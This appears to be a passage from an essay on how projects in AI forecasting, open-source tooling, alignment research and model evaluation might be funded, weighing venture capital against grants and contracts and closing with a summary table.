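Suppose the nonprofit moves its work into a company, and a $100 million venture fund buys 20% of it for $4 million. That money could replace the donors' $800,000 a year for five years, but the fund would probably expect the company to spend it in about two years, mostly on growth.

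The company starts with $1.2 million in sales. By the earlier fund arithmetic, it would need roughly $83 million in sales to return the whole fund, about 70 times as much, which means growing by 70% a year for eight years. There aren't enough health agencies or AI developers for the contract and evaluation fees to grow that fast. At the present price, hosting would need more than 8,000 customers, up from 40.

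The company would therefore choose what to build based on what sells hosting. The free software might improve, because it attracts customers. The company could keep publishing forecasts as advertising. Unpaid tests of AI models would be much harder to justify, especially if the models' developers might buy hosting or the whole company. If growth stalled after two years, the company would need new money, but its former donors might find it difficult to support a business.

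The government contract and the evaluation fees would meet the four conditions about as well as before. The big changes are that investors could end the project by refusing a second round, and that the unpaid work would have to compete with growth for money. The one gain is that, if 8,000 organisations do want the software, the company could hire far more engineers than donors would have paid for.

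The nonprofit could try to get some of that gain while keeping its public work separate. It could move only the hosting business into a company with investors and charge that company 5% of sales for the name and the software. At $400,000 of sales, the nonprofit would get $20,000 a year, much less than the $250,000 surplus it gives up. The fee would exceed that surplus once sales passed $5 million, and at $20 million it would exceed what donors give now.

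### When to choose venture capital

Venture capital makes sense when thousands of customers would benefit from the product, can tell whether it works, and would lose something if it didn't. The project should also need to spend heavily before those customers arrive, and its founders should be able to accept that someone else may own it in eight years. If a sale to an AI developer would destroy the project's value to the public, venture capital is a poor choice even if the market is large.

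Vals AI's business may reward the right work. The company tests how well AI systems do specialised work and raised $40 million from investors in August, according to newmoney's *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*. A company choosing a model to review contracts wants an honest comparison and will notice if the chosen model keeps making mistakes. There are also far more companies choosing AI models than developing them. But if Vals AI earned most of its money from the developers it ranks, it would have a reason to rate their models too highly.

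| Kind of project | Money that suits it | Main danger | When to take venture capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public forecasts of rare or distant risks | Grants, an endowment, funds that give away profits | Nobody can check the forecasts for years | Almost never |
| Forecasts for organisations | Government contracts, sponsored tournaments, private hosting | Clients choose all the questions | When thousands of organisations would buy much the same product |
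| Open-source tools | Hosting and support, loans repaid from revenue, grants for features only researchers need | The free version gets worse | When hosting could become very large and a foundation holds the name |
| Alignment research | Pooled funds, grants, payment after results | The money stops after one round | When customers can use and check the same methods |
| Evaluations the public must trust | A levy with assigned evaluators, grants, small disclosed fees | Developers choose their own judges | Rarely, and never from a developer it evaluates |
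| Tests that help customers fix or choose AI systems | Subscriptions and service fees | Rare, dangerous failures get too little attention | Often, if most of the income comes from users of AI rather than its developers |
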